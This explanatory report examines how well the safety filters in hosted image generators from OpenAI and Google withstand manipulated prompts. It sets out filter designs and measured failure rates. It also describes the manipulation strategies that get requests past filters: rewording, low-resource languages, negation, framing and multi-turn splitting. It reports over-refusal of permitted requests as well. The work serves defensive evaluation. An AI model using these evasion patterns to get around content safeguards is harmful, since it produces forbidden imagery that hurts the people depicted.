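# How well safety filters in hosted text-to-image services withstand manipulated prompts, from version to version

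## What is a safety filter in a hosted image generator, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The best-known generators, including OpenAI's image models in ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana models in the Gemini app, are hosted services. This means the model runs on the company's computers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

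Each company has a content policy that prohibits certain pictures, typically sexual, violent, hateful or deceptive ones, and enforces it with software around the model. A safety filter is any component that refuses, alters or blocks a request or an image because of the policy. A service's filters together make up its safety stack. Some users try to get a forbidden picture by changing the text of the request until a filter misjudges it. This is prompt manipulation, often called a "jailbreak" in the literature. A filter is robust to the extent that it still stops forbidden pictures despite such changes.

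Much of the published testing measures something slightly different from robustness as defined here, and the difference matters for nearly every reported result in this field.

### From prompt to picture

Older generators have two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to descriptions with similar meanings. An image model then turns those numbers into a picture. In most of these systems the image model is a diffusion model, which engineers train by adding random noise to many captioned pictures and having the model learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the encoder's numbers to steer each step towards the description.

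Newer models handle text and images in one network. According to OpenAI's (2025) addendum to the GPT-4o system card (a document on a model's risks, tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a release), the company's earlier generator, DALL·E, is a diffusion model, while GPT-4o generates images autoregressively. This means that it produces its output in sequence, with each piece depending on the pieces before it, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. Image generation is also part of the same model that handles the conversation. Google, too, builds its image models on general-purpose ones. Nano Banana Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card*), and Nano Banana 2 is based on Gemini 3 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card*).

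This change both helps and hinders filtering. A bare diffusion model always produces an image, so any refusal has to come from the software around it. A model with language training can act as a filter itself by declining a request or drawing something harmless instead. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to do this, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). But a model with wide knowledge of the world can probably also work out what a roundabout description refers to, where an older model would have drawn a muddle.

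Most filters still run outside the model, at one of two points. Filters in the prompt layer check the request before the model makes an image, and filters in the image layer check the finished image before the user sees it.

Some safety measures are not filters in this sense. Google DeepMind filters and labels its training data to reduce harmful content, which changes what a model can draw but doesn't refuse any requests. Both companies also attach invisible watermarks and provenance records to their images, which help people trace them. These may limit the damage from a violative image (one that breaks the service's policy), but they don't stop the service from producing it.

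### Hosted services and downloadable models

Users can download some image models, such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, and run them on their own machines. They can remove any filter that comes with such a model, so they don't need to manipulate prompts to get past it. On a hosted service, users can't access the filters themselves, and changing the request is one of the few ways they can try to get past them.

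Researchers nevertheless run a large share of their experiments on downloadable models, because these are cheap, don't change between tests, and let anyone repeat the experiment. But the resulting success rates are not a reliable guide to ChatGPT or Gemini.

Results from downloadable models don't carry over to hosted services partly because the systems under test differ. An experiment on a downloadable model usually tests a prompt against one known filter. A hosted service has several filters, mostly undisclosed, and a prompt that passes a text check may still produce an image that an image filter blocks. Researchers running a model on their own machine can also calculate how each change to a prompt affects the network's internal values, and they can try as often as they like. A hosted service returns only an image or a refusal, usually charges for each attempt, and may close the account.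 (OpenAI reports in the biological-risk section of its system card that it has suspended some accounts over continuing misuse.) Finally, a prompt that exploits a quirk of one text encoder may not work on a network with a different design.

Results on downloadable models will often overstate the danger to hosted ones, but they can also understate it. A weak model may produce an incoherent image from an indirect prompt, which the experimenter records as a failed attempt, while a stronger hosted model, given the same prompt, produces the picture the policy forbids. Experiments on downloadable models are good evidence of how manipulation works but poor evidence of how often it works on a hosted service, which only tests on the service itself can settle.

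### Three ways to end up with an unwanted picture

Suppose a tester sends a request to a hosted service, gets back a picture that many people would object to, and reports that the filter failed. At least three things could have happened.

A company's policy may permit a picture that a researcher counts as harmful. For example, the company might allow satirical images of politicians, while the researcher counts any fabricated image of a politician as harmful. The filter then lets the picture through because the company wanted it to. In some cases there will be a strong argument that the policy is too permissive, but a filter that enforced it more accurately would still allow the picture.

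In another case, the policy forbids the picture, but the filter misses a tester's open request for it in ordinary words. This is a failure of coverage or accuracy. Perhaps nobody trained the filter on that kind of content, or the company set it too leniently. Such a gap can be worse in practice than any weakness to manipulation, since it takes no skill to find, but it doesn't show how the filter handles disguised requests.

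A filter fails to be robust in the strict sense only if the policy forbids the picture, the safety stack blocks the plain request, and a manipulated version of the same request produces the picture. To show this, a tester needs the company's policy, a plain request as a control, and a person or program to judge the final image. The judging is easy to overlook, but it is necessary because manipulated prompts often lose the forbidden content, and a prompt that passes every filter but produces a harmless image does not show a failure.

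The target concept is the kind of forbidden content that a tester tries to obtain, such as nudity, gore or a false election scene. The success rate is the share of test attempts that produce an image that violates the service's policy. Researchers usually call it the attack success rate, or ASR.

A made-up example shows how much the control matters. Testers send each of two services 100 plain requests for forbidden pictures, then a manipulated version of each request.

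| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests that yield a violative image | 5 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Manipulated requests that yield a violative image | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Requests stopped when plain that succeed when manipulated | 35 of 95 (37%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

(The last row assumes that every request that succeeded in plain form also succeeded in manipulated form.) Service A has the better filters if they are judged only by the success rate on manipulated prompts. In the strict sense, Service B is more robust, because rewording a request gains an attacker very little there. But Service B is also clearly less safe, because plain requests succeed half the time. Robustness is therefore not the same as safety. A service with no filters could never fail a strict test of robustness, because it would have no refusals for an attacker to get around. The strict measure is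 therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate on plain requests.

Published tests seldom give separate failure rates for plain and manipulated requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports how often "challenging prompts", which the company wrote to produce forbidden images across all its policy categories, end with a violative image on the user's screen (1.09% of prompts for one of the two models). The card lists jailbreak attempts in an "other" category, together with religious satire and compromising depictions of real people. The overall figure therefore seems to mix missed plain requests with missed manipulated ones, in proportions that OpenAI does not give. Because OpenAI grades the images against its own rules, the figure does not count images that its policy allows.

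Outside researchers tend to have the opposite problem. *Safety Evaluation of Google's Gemini Nano Banana Image Model*, a small preprint, combines single prompts, longer conversations, ambiguous wording and deliberate exploits in 24 attempts across eight cases. Two people sorted the images into safe, suggestive and explicit. Google's policy may not forbid everything they labeled suggestive, and even if it did, 24 attempts would be too few to estimate a failure rate for any one type of request.

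The boundary between a plain request and a manipulated one is less firm than the definition implies. People may describe something vaguely because they don't know the word for it, or phrase a request politely out of habit, and the text alone doesn't show whether they are trying to fool a filter. A workable approach is to ignore intent, choose one direct wording for each target concept, and count every departure from it as a manipulation. Because the direct wording is set by convention, two research groups that choose different ones will get somewhat different results from the same service.

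### The versions

The table lists the models that come up most often in the literature, along with the newest releases from both companies. The right-hand column gives the models' other names, since a study may use any of them.

| Version | Company | Release | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | OpenAI | April 2022 (limited preview) | |
| DALL·E 3 | OpenAI | October 2023 | |
| GPT-4o image generation | OpenAI | March 2025 | gpt-image-1 in the API, from April 2025 |
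| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 16 December 2025 | ChatGPT Images 1.5 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | 21 April 2026 | GPT-Images 2.0 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | OpenAI | 8 September 2026 | GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and -Flare |
| Images 2.6 | OpenAI | 4 November 2026 | GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and Flare |
| Nano Banana | Google | August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 20 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Image |
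| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 26 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | Google | by November 2026 | |
| Nano Banana 3 | Google | 8 December 2026 | |

Sources differ by a month on when the Nano Banana series began. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* gives September 2025, while Raisinghani (2026), writing for Google in *Nano Banana 2*, and Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI releases new image model*, give August. OpenAI offers two models side by side, Sunburst and Flare. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, takes Sunburst to be the stronger. OpenAI recommends Sunburst for precise editing and Flare for fast everyday work.

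Three of the rows cover versions so recent that they have had little or no outside testing. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6. Google launched Nano Banana 3 on 8 December 2026, and the intermediate version 2.1 had reached the Google Pics app the month before (Keverenge, 2026, *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds*). OpenAI alone released four versions in the eleven months up to November 2026, and a careful study can easily take that long to design, run and publish.

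A new release brings a new model, but the filters around it may not be new. OpenAI writes that the safety stack of Images 2.0 has the same foundations as that of 1.5, with additions, and that the same is true of 2.5 relative to 2.0. A comparison of two versions may therefore be comparing two models behind rather similar filters.

### Who has an interest in the answer

People who could be shown in fabricated images have the most direct interest in robust filters. OpenAI warned with both Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 that, without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events. Regulators are watching for the same reason, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* links their scrutiny to deepfakes, scams and non-consensual imagery. Businesses that build products on an API depend on filters they did not write and mostly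 cannot inspect.

Safety filters can also block harmless requests. In a post titled *Nano Banana Pro* on Google's developer forum, a seller of lingerie and sleepwear complained that the service kept blocking neutral product pictures. This is one person's account, but the problem is general enough to have a name, over-refusal. A robustness figure alone doesn't show how often a filter does this, since a filter that blocked every request would be perfectly robust.

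The success rate of test prompts can't be used to estimate how many violative images reach users. About 1% of OpenAI's test prompts succeeded, but OpenAI wrote them to provoke violations and cautions that they do not reflect ordinary traffic. It would therefore be wrong to apply that rate to the 4 billion images made each week and conclude that about 40 million are violative. The true number depends on how many people try to get such images, how hard they try and how often, and neither of the two system cards gives figures for these.

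## How are the filters built, and how has their design changed?

In 2022 OpenAI's image generator probably checked requests against a list of forbidden words. By 2026 the company was using a language model to check each request against its policies and another model to check the finished picture. The early history is less certain because OpenAI published few details about the filters of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, so outsiders had to infer their design from how the services responded. For GPT-4o image generation and later models, OpenAI's system cards describe what each component does but give few details about how it works.

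| Version | Before the picture exists | Once the picture exists |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | A list of forbidden words, then probably a comparison with known forbidden descriptions | Unclear |
| DALL·E 3 | A language model that refuses or rewrites the request, then a text filter | Probably an image filter |
| GPT-4o image generation | Refusals by the chat model, then blocking of prompts | Blocking of finished images |
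| Images 2.0 | Text classifiers, then a reasoning model that checks text and uploaded images; in thinking mode, training to draw something safe | The same reasoning model |
| Images 2.5 | Policy checks by a language model, then a reasoning model that checks text and uploaded images | The same reasoning model |

The first two rows are outside researchers' inferences, and the other three come from OpenAI.

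### DALL·E 2: a word list and a second check

Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, reconstructed the filters of both DALL·E versions by sending prompts and observing the responses. They concluded that DALL·E 2 had at least two filters on the request. The first was a blocklist, a list of words and names that the service rejects wherever they appear. It seems to have included the names of some political leaders. A blocklist takes almost no computing power to run, and a company can extend it in minutes. But it blocks a word regardless of how it is used, so a list that contained "bloody" would also block a request for a Bloody Mary.

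DALL·E 2 also rejected requests that the blocklist had missed, which points to at least one more filter. The researchers could not establish how it worked, but they suggest it may be a similarity check. Such a filter stores the numbers that the text encoder produces for a set of forbidden descriptions, and rejects a prompt if its numbers are too close to those of any description. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

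A similarity check can catch a forbidden description that shares no words with the stored ones, which a blocklist can't do. The company has to choose how similar a prompt must be to a stored description before the filter rejects it. A filter with a low threshold catches more forbidden prompts but also rejects harmless ones on related subjects.

### DALL·E 3: a language model in front

According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT as its image generator. This put a language model between the user and the image model. The language model rewrites each prompt into a longer, more detailed description, because image models draw better pictures from fuller descriptions.

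The rewriting also works as a filter. The language model may decline a request outright, or remove part of it, such as a public figure's name, and pass on the rest. It may also keep the subject but describe it more mildly, which Villa and colleagues call softening.

They could measure softening because OpenAI's API returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture. To score the two texts, they used OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate tool that rates a text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a vector (a list of numbers that has a length, like an arrow) and compared its length before and after the rewriting:

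change in toxicity = (length after − length before) ÷ length before × 100%

If the vector shrank from 0.80 to 0.13, for instance, the change would be about −84%. The researchers sent 42 English prompts in three variants each, and DALL·E 3 accepted 33 in total. For those 33, the median change was −83.72% and the mean was −64.46%.

Measured toxicity cannot fall by more than 100%, so with a mean change of −64%, the 16 prompts whose toxicity fell less than the median must have changed by only about −27% to −44% on average. The language model therefore removed most of the measured toxicity from half of the accepted prompts and much less from the rest.

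These figures are for text only. A milder description probably leads to a milder picture, but the softening test did not measure that. The figures also leave out the requests that DALL·E 3 rejected, which may well have been the harshest. Rewritten prompts tend to be longer, so some of the drop could come from harmless added detail that lowers the scores while the objectionable part remains.

A text filter seems to check the rewritten prompt. The researchers also found signs of an image filter at the end of the process. They suggest it may contain an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) or facial recognition for public figures. These suggestions are based partly on earlier research and on the limited details in OpenAI's system cards, so there is better evidence for where each filter sits than for how it works.

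DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and later accepted the same prompt, or the reverse. The researchers attribute this to the rewriting step, which uses a language model whose output can vary from one run to the next. A blocklist gives the same result every time, but when a language model is part of the filtering, a single attempt is weak evidence of how a service treats a prompt.

### Whether DALL·E 3 kept the old filter

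OpenAI may have kept DALL·E 2's filter and only put the language model in front of it. Villa and colleagues tested this by sending both versions the same 84 adversarial prompts, which were designed to obtain forbidden pictures and written in languages with relatively little text on the internet.

| | DALL·E 3 accepted | DALL·E 3 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 accepted | 47 | 11 |
| DALL·E 2 rejected | 8 | 18 |

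DALL·E 3 accepted 8 of the 26 prompts that DALL·E 2 rejected, so it did not apply the old filter to the same text.

But OpenAI might have placed the old filter after the rewriting step, where it would have checked a milder text. To test this, the researchers took 100 of the most toxic rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had turned into pictures and sent them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. An identical filter after the rewriting step would have stopped those 23 in DALL·E 3 too.

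This rules out an exact copy of the old filter, but OpenAI may still have used the same type of filter with different contents or settings. Engineers often retrain the text encoder between model generations, and the researchers note that retraining would probably change how a similarity check behaves even if nobody had redesigned the check.

The comparison gives no reason to think that the newer filters were stricter. DALL·E 2 accepted 58 of the 84 prompts and DALL·E 3 accepted 55. Only DALL·E 2 accepted 11 of the prompts and only DALL·E 3 accepted 8 others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The versions differed mainly in which prompts they stopped. The comparison also does not report what share of the accepted prompts led to violative images.

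The researchers also checked whether either service's safety stack included the Moderation API. DALL·E 3 accepted 19 prompts that the API flagged as harmful, and the API also flagged 11 of the rewritten prompts that led to pictures. DALL·E 2 accepted one flagged prompt. The researchers concluded that neither service used the API to reject requests. For DALL·E 2, that conclusion rests on a single prompt, and OpenAI could have been running the same classifier internally with a more lenient threshold.

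DALL·E 3's filters were far stricter than the public tool. Across 3,402 prompts in 27 languages, DALL·E 3 rejected 344 of the 363 that the tool flagged (95%) and 1,308 of the 3,039 that the tool did not flag (43%). Part of that difference may be because the tool is weaker in languages other than English, since nearly all the prompts were translations.

### GPT-4o: refusals by the chat model and a narrower policy

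OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) states that the GPT-4o generator benefits from the company's existing safety infrastructure and from lessons learned with DALL·E and with Sora, its video generator. The first safety layer was the chat model, which now also made the images and could refuse a request in conversation. A second layer could block the prompt, and a third could block the finished image.

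OpenAI measured what the chat model's refusals added to prompt blocking and output blocking. It hired outside testers to try to get around the safeguards, turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test, and ran the test with and without the refusals. The refusals raised the share of outcomes that complied with policy from 95.5% to 97.1%. But they also lowered the share of permitted requests that the service fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%, so most of the over-refusal in this test came from the chat model.

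OpenAI was changing its policy at the same time. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post from the week of the launch, the company's head of model behavior wrote that OpenAI was replacing blanket refusals on sensitive subjects with narrower rules meant to prevent actual harm. Blanket rules are easy to automate. For example, a list of names does much to enforce a ban on all pictures of politicians. If the policy permits some of those pictures, the filter also has to account for what each picture would show and how people might use it. OpenAI's later designs take more account of this context.

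The policy change also complicates comparisons across versions, since GPT-4o's policy may allow some pictures that DALL·E 3 refused.

### Images 2.0: a reasoning model and safe completion

A request to Images 2.0 first goes through safety classifiers, according to OpenAI's card for that version. A text classifier is a program trained on labeled examples to sort new text into categories, such as permitted and forbidden. If the classifiers find a violation, the service refuses the request before it reaches the image generator.

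Requests that pass this stage go to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, which it trained to reason about its content policies. The model checks all the text and any images that go into the generator, and the service stops the request if the model finds a violation. If the generator produces a picture, the model checks that too before the user sees it. At least two different programs therefore check the text. The reasoning model predates April 2026, since OpenAI lists improvements to it among the changes it had made since the GPT-4o launch.

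The pictures had also become harder to check. Images 2.0 can draw dense, accurate text, so a harmful picture may be a neat diagram, which an image classifier that only recognized nudity and gore would pass. OpenAI tested whether the model could produce infographics that would help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to review the results. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images, which the reasoning model applies to every input and output.

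The larger change in Images 2.0 came with thinking mode, in which the system reasons about a request and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to respond to a forbidden request by making a safe picture, a technique it calls safe completion. DALL·E 3's softening had a similar effect, but seems to have been partly a by-product of rewriting prompts for better pictures.

OpenAI compared thinking mode with the ordinary instant mode on 3,112 adversarial prompts. It counted the violative images each mode generated, including those the filters would have caught. In instant mode, 685 of 3,112 images (22.0%) were violative, compared with 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) in thinking mode. The thinking-mode test produced more images in total because OpenAI ran the prompts more than once to collect enough violative images to study.

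Thinking mode generated violative images less than a third as often as instant mode, but almost as many would have reached the user after filtering. With the filters included, 99.2% of attempts in thinking mode ended safely, compared with 99.1% in instant mode, because the filters caught a smaller share of thinking mode's violative images. A likely reason is that safe completion mostly removed obvious cases, which the filters would have caught anyway, and left those that are hard for any component to recognize. If so, the two safeguards overlap heavily, and estimating their combined effect from their separate success rates would overstate it.

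Safe completion also makes the refusal rate a poor measure of protection. With Images 2.5, 77.0% of OpenAI's test prompts for the Sunburst model ended in a safe picture and only 21.9% in a block.

### Images 2.5: policy checks by a language model

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes the first stage as policy checks by a large language model, which OpenAI directs with "special-purpose safety prompts", rather than the text classifiers described in the 2.0 card.

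An ordinary classifier learns the policy from thousands of examples that people have labeled, so engineers usually have to relabel examples and retrain it to change a rule. With a language model, the company can write the rule into the model's instructions and edit it there. A language model can also use general knowledge to identify what an unusual description refers to. But it usually needs more computing power than a small classifier, and the wording of its instructions can affect its decisions in ways that are hard to predict.

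OpenAI may not have replaced the classifiers entirely. In the 2.5 card, it still mentions text and image classifiers as part of the stack since GPT-4o, but does not explain how the work is now divided between them and the language model. OpenAI clearly describes the change in the first stage, but the cards include no test that isolates its effect.

The 2.5 card also describes analyzing uploaded images together with their prompts. This matters most for editing. A photograph of a real person is usually harmless, and so is an instruction to change someone's clothes, but together they can amount to a request for a sexual image of someone who never agreed to it. Checking the photograph and the text separately could miss this.

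OpenAI also made a smaller change to its description of the reasoning model. In the 2.0 card, it described training the model to reason about content policies, and in the 2.5 card, about "prompt intent and content policies". A filter that considers intent can treat two requests for nearly the same picture differently, for example when one includes an explanation that suggests deception. This could help against disguised requests, but it could also introduce a new source of error, because the filter can infer intent only from the text and images, and people can misstate their purpose.

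OpenAI's Images 2.6 can also make animated GIFs. An output filter for these has to check the frames together, since an animation can show something that no single frame does.

### What Google discloses

Google's published descriptions are not detailed enough to reconstruct a similar history. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, lists six kinds of safety measure. Four are part of making the model: filtering the training data, conditional pre-training, supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that people or other programs rate highly. The fifth is a set of safety policies and goals, and the sixth is "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". The card contains no other information about the filters.

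The card does not give the number or order of the filters, or distinguish checks on the prompt from checks on the picture. Google DeepMind's card for Nano Banana Pro, published three months earlier, has the same six items, so the two cards don't show whether Google changed its filters between the versions.

Google says more about who does the testing. Both cards describe specialist teams that look for weaknesses by hand, assessors from outside the group that developed the model, and a review before release. Neither card gives results from any of this work, though both include detailed tables that rate the models' picture quality against competitors' products. For more on content safety, Google refers readers to the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the general-purpose models on which the image models are built.

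The policy areas also seem to come from those general-purpose models. Both cards list child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The last mainly concerns text. Neither card lists deceptive pictures of real people and events, although Google introduces the list with "including", so it may be incomplete. OpenAI, by contrast, gives separate results for categories such as political content, extremism and self-harm.

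Google discloses somewhat more than OpenAI about training. Google lists the stages of training, whereas OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention training-data filtering and safe-completion training but don't set out the stages. Google names its training methods but doesn't describe what they taught the model to refuse. If a Nano Banana model declines a request, an outsider can't tell from the cards whether the model itself or a separate filter was responsible.

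## Why can a manipulated prompt pass one layer and be stopped by the next?

A prompt filter must predict from the text alone what the image generator would draw. The two are usually separate programs with different training, so they can interpret the same text differently. A manipulated prompt can therefore pass the filter and still lead the generator to produce a forbidden image. The image layer may still stop it, because that layer checks the finished picture rather than the wording.

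### How a filter and a generator come to disagree

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision about a prompt based on only part of its meaning. For example, the similarity check that DALL·E 2 may have used has a threshold, but the image model behind it does not, so a prompt that scores just under the threshold can produce nearly the same picture as one that scores just over it. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), which proposes a defense for diffusion models, gives this as the reason similarity checks miss reworded requests.

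A filter can fail because the generator interprets a prompt better than the filter does, for instance when a filter trained mostly on English receives a request in another language that the generator handles well. It can also fail because the generator interprets the prompt less well. Villa and colleagues found that the language model in front of DALL·E 3's image model interpreted negation correctly but misjudged the resulting picture, because the image model largely ignored the negation. They compared a description with its negation in a public version of CLIP, the type of text encoder behind DALL·E, and got a cosine similarity of 95.64%, where identical texts would score 100%. They suspect the cause is CLIP's training, which covers what a picture shows and hardly ever what it leaves out.

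Better language skills alone are therefore not enough for a filter, because it has to predict how one particular generator will respond. *Latent Guard* (2024) describes a filter that looks for forbidden concepts in a numerical encoding of the prompt instead of classifying its words. That probably brings the filter closer to what the image model works from, but it still has to predict the image before the model generates it.

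The gap also changes when generators improve. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two diffusion models with five newer models that handle language and images together. All seven were downloadable, and the researchers switched off the external filters, so the results apply to the generators alone. On 50 prompts with complicated wording, the diffusion models produced damaged images (meaningless shapes, or the words of the prompt drawn as text) 80% and 66% of the time. None of the newer models did so more than 4.5% of the time. The diffusion models failed about as often on harmless versions of the same prompts, so the forbidden content was not the cause.

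The same researchers translated a set of forbidden requests into Chinese. The automated judge flagged no images from either diffusion model, while three of the newer models averaged between 18% and 24%. The older generators had been safe by accident, because a prompt obscure enough to pass a filter was often too obscure for them to interpret. Stronger generators lose that protection because they can interpret such prompts, so the filter has to interpret them at least as well.

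### Kinds of prompt manipulation

The literature describes many manipulations, but most of them exploit one of five gaps:

- Vocabulary: the filter links a forbidden idea to certain words, while the generator can draw it from other descriptions.
- Language coverage: the filter works poorly in a language that the rest of the system can still follow.
- Negation: the filter takes account of a negating word that the generator mostly ignores.
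- Framing: a story or stated purpose makes the request seem acceptable without changing what the picture would show.
- Several turns: the user spreads the request over a conversation, so that no single message contains enough of it to alarm a filter that checks messages one at a time.

Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 tended to accept more forbidden requests in languages with less text on the web, although results varied widely among those languages. In one of them, it produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful images as in English, as measured by an automated classifier.

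A filter that withstands one kind of manipulation may still fail against another. *AEIOU* (2024), another paper on defenses, makes this point about methods of disguising prompts. These methods all keep the harmful intent while making the prompt look less unsafe, but each changes a different feature of the text. For example, a filter hardened against new vocabulary may be no better at tracking a request spread across several messages.

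### Why the image layer is a separate obstacle

A manipulated prompt must look mild enough to pass the prompt layer, yet be clear enough for the generator to draw the forbidden content. But the more clearly the image shows that content, the more easily the image layer can usually recognize it. Many manipulations therefore pass every text filter and are stopped at the image layer.

DALL·E 3 seems to have blocked some requests only after generating an image. When Villa and colleagues timed its responses, most rejections came within five seconds, too soon for a finished picture. A smaller group came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for a successful image. The researchers attribute these later rejections to an image filter that blocked pictures whose prompts had passed the text checks.

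Prompt filters can do better than image filters. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of forbidden requests, compared simple filters of both kinds, and two prompt filters did better than two image filters. One prompt filter was a keyword list that the researchers had built themselves, which probably helped it on their benchmark. One image filter was good at recognizing pornography but much weaker on other content.

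### Where the picture is not enough

Some pictures are harmful only because of context they don't show. *PRJ* (2025), a paper on judging generated images, gives the example of a red armband, which may be innocent or hateful depending on its historical and political associations. Training an image filter to recognize nudity and blood does little to help it make this distinction.

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, measured how much this matters. Eight people labeled 1,500 images from five downloadable models, and the researchers then ran three moderation tools on the same images. The table gives the results for OpenAI's Moderation API, which can rate images as well as text. Recall is the share of harmful images that the tool flagged. The ranking score (AUC) is the chance that the tool rates a random harmful image above a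 random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how much the labelers agreed with one another, from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement).

| Content | Recall | Ranking score | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 68.6% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Sexual content | 30.4% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
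| Hate speech | 4.3% | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The low recall has two causes. For self-harm, the tool very reliably scored harmful images above harmless ones but flagged few of the harmful ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. (The researchers also counted mildly harmful images as harmful, which makes low recall more likely.) For stereotypes and hate speech, the tool's scores were no better than chance at separating harmful images from harmless ones, so no threshold would have helped.

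That second result is partly unfair to the tool. It has no specific category for either kind of image, so the researchers had to use its highest score in any category. But Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial moderation service, also caught only 6.8% of the hateful images, though it was right about every image it flagged as hateful. People also agreed less about these images, so part of the difficulty is deciding which images are hateful. None of these results cover the image filters inside ChatGPT or Gemini, which may be much better.

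A picture can also be harmful because of what someone can do with it, as with a forged record or a diagram of a dangerous procedure. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 669 requests for such pictures to 11 image generators, including models from OpenAI and Google. The generators refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. The researchers then tested five specialized safety filters on 500 of the harmful images. The filters caught between 1.6% and 44% when given only the image. Meta's Llama Guard 4 went from 14.6% to 43.0% when it was also given the prompt.

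That looks like a good reason to give image filters the prompt, but the benchmark included only prompts with a clear harmful objective, because human reviewers removed the rest. A disguised prompt would help a filter less, and its wording might even mislead the filter about the picture. A prompt can't mislead an image filter that doesn't receive it, but that filter also lacks any useful information the prompt contains.

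More careful questions improved detection even when the model didn't see the prompt. Zhu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.4 judge the images alone. It caught 62.6% of the harmful ones under a general safety policy and 90.8% when they broke the judgment into separate conditions about what each image would enable, so much of the evidence was in the images themselves. Neither test produced false alarms on 200 harmless images. The conditions followed the same five categories that the researchers had used to build the benchmark, so the method would probably do less well on other material.

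The missing context may also be in other pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) tested five commercial generators on picture stories in which each prompt and image looked harmless alone but the sequence was hateful. Depending on the generator, 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories conveyed the hateful message. The best existing detector caught only 67.5% of the hateful stories, even when it was given all the images together. A monitor that instead tracked the conversation as it progressed caught 97.3% of the stories built from prompts alone and 92.6% of those that began with an uploaded image, with almost no false alarms.

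### Do the two layers fail on the same requests?

Two layers protect better than one only if they miss different things. If every policy-violating image that got past the image layer had also got past the prompt layer, the prompt layer would add nothing. The card for Images 2.0 is detailed enough to check how much the two layers' failures overlap.

OpenAI generated images from its adversarial prompts and used an automated grader to identify the violative ones by consensus of ten judgments. It then checked separately whether each layer would have caught each case. Every violative image therefore has two verdicts, one per layer, although in normal use a request blocked by the prompt layer never produces an image. Subtraction gives the rows for both layers and for the image layer alone.

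| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative images | 685 | 464 |
| Image layer caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Both layers caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image layer caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 | 49 |
| At least one layer caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
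| Neither layer caught | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The layers fail independently if a miss by one tells you nothing about whether the other will miss too. In that case, the share of images that escape both is the product of the two miss rates:

instant mode: 12.7% × 22.8% × 685 ≈ 20 images

thinking mode: 23.1% × 52.2% × 464 ≈ 56 images

The actual numbers were 27 and 58. In instant mode the image layer missed 87 images in total, so the overlap could have been anywhere from 0 to 87. An overlap of 27 is much closer to what we would expect if the layers were independent than to complete overlap.

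The two layers may still tend to miss the same cases. In instant mode, the prompt layer missed 31% of the images that the image layer had missed (27 of 87), but only 22% of those the image layer had caught (129 of 598). If the layers were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about 5% of the time by a chi-squared test, so the evidence is borderline. In thinking mode, the two rates were almost the same, at 54% and 52%. But OpenAI repeated prompts in that mode, so some of the 464 images probably share a prompt, and they provide less evidence than 464 separate cases would.

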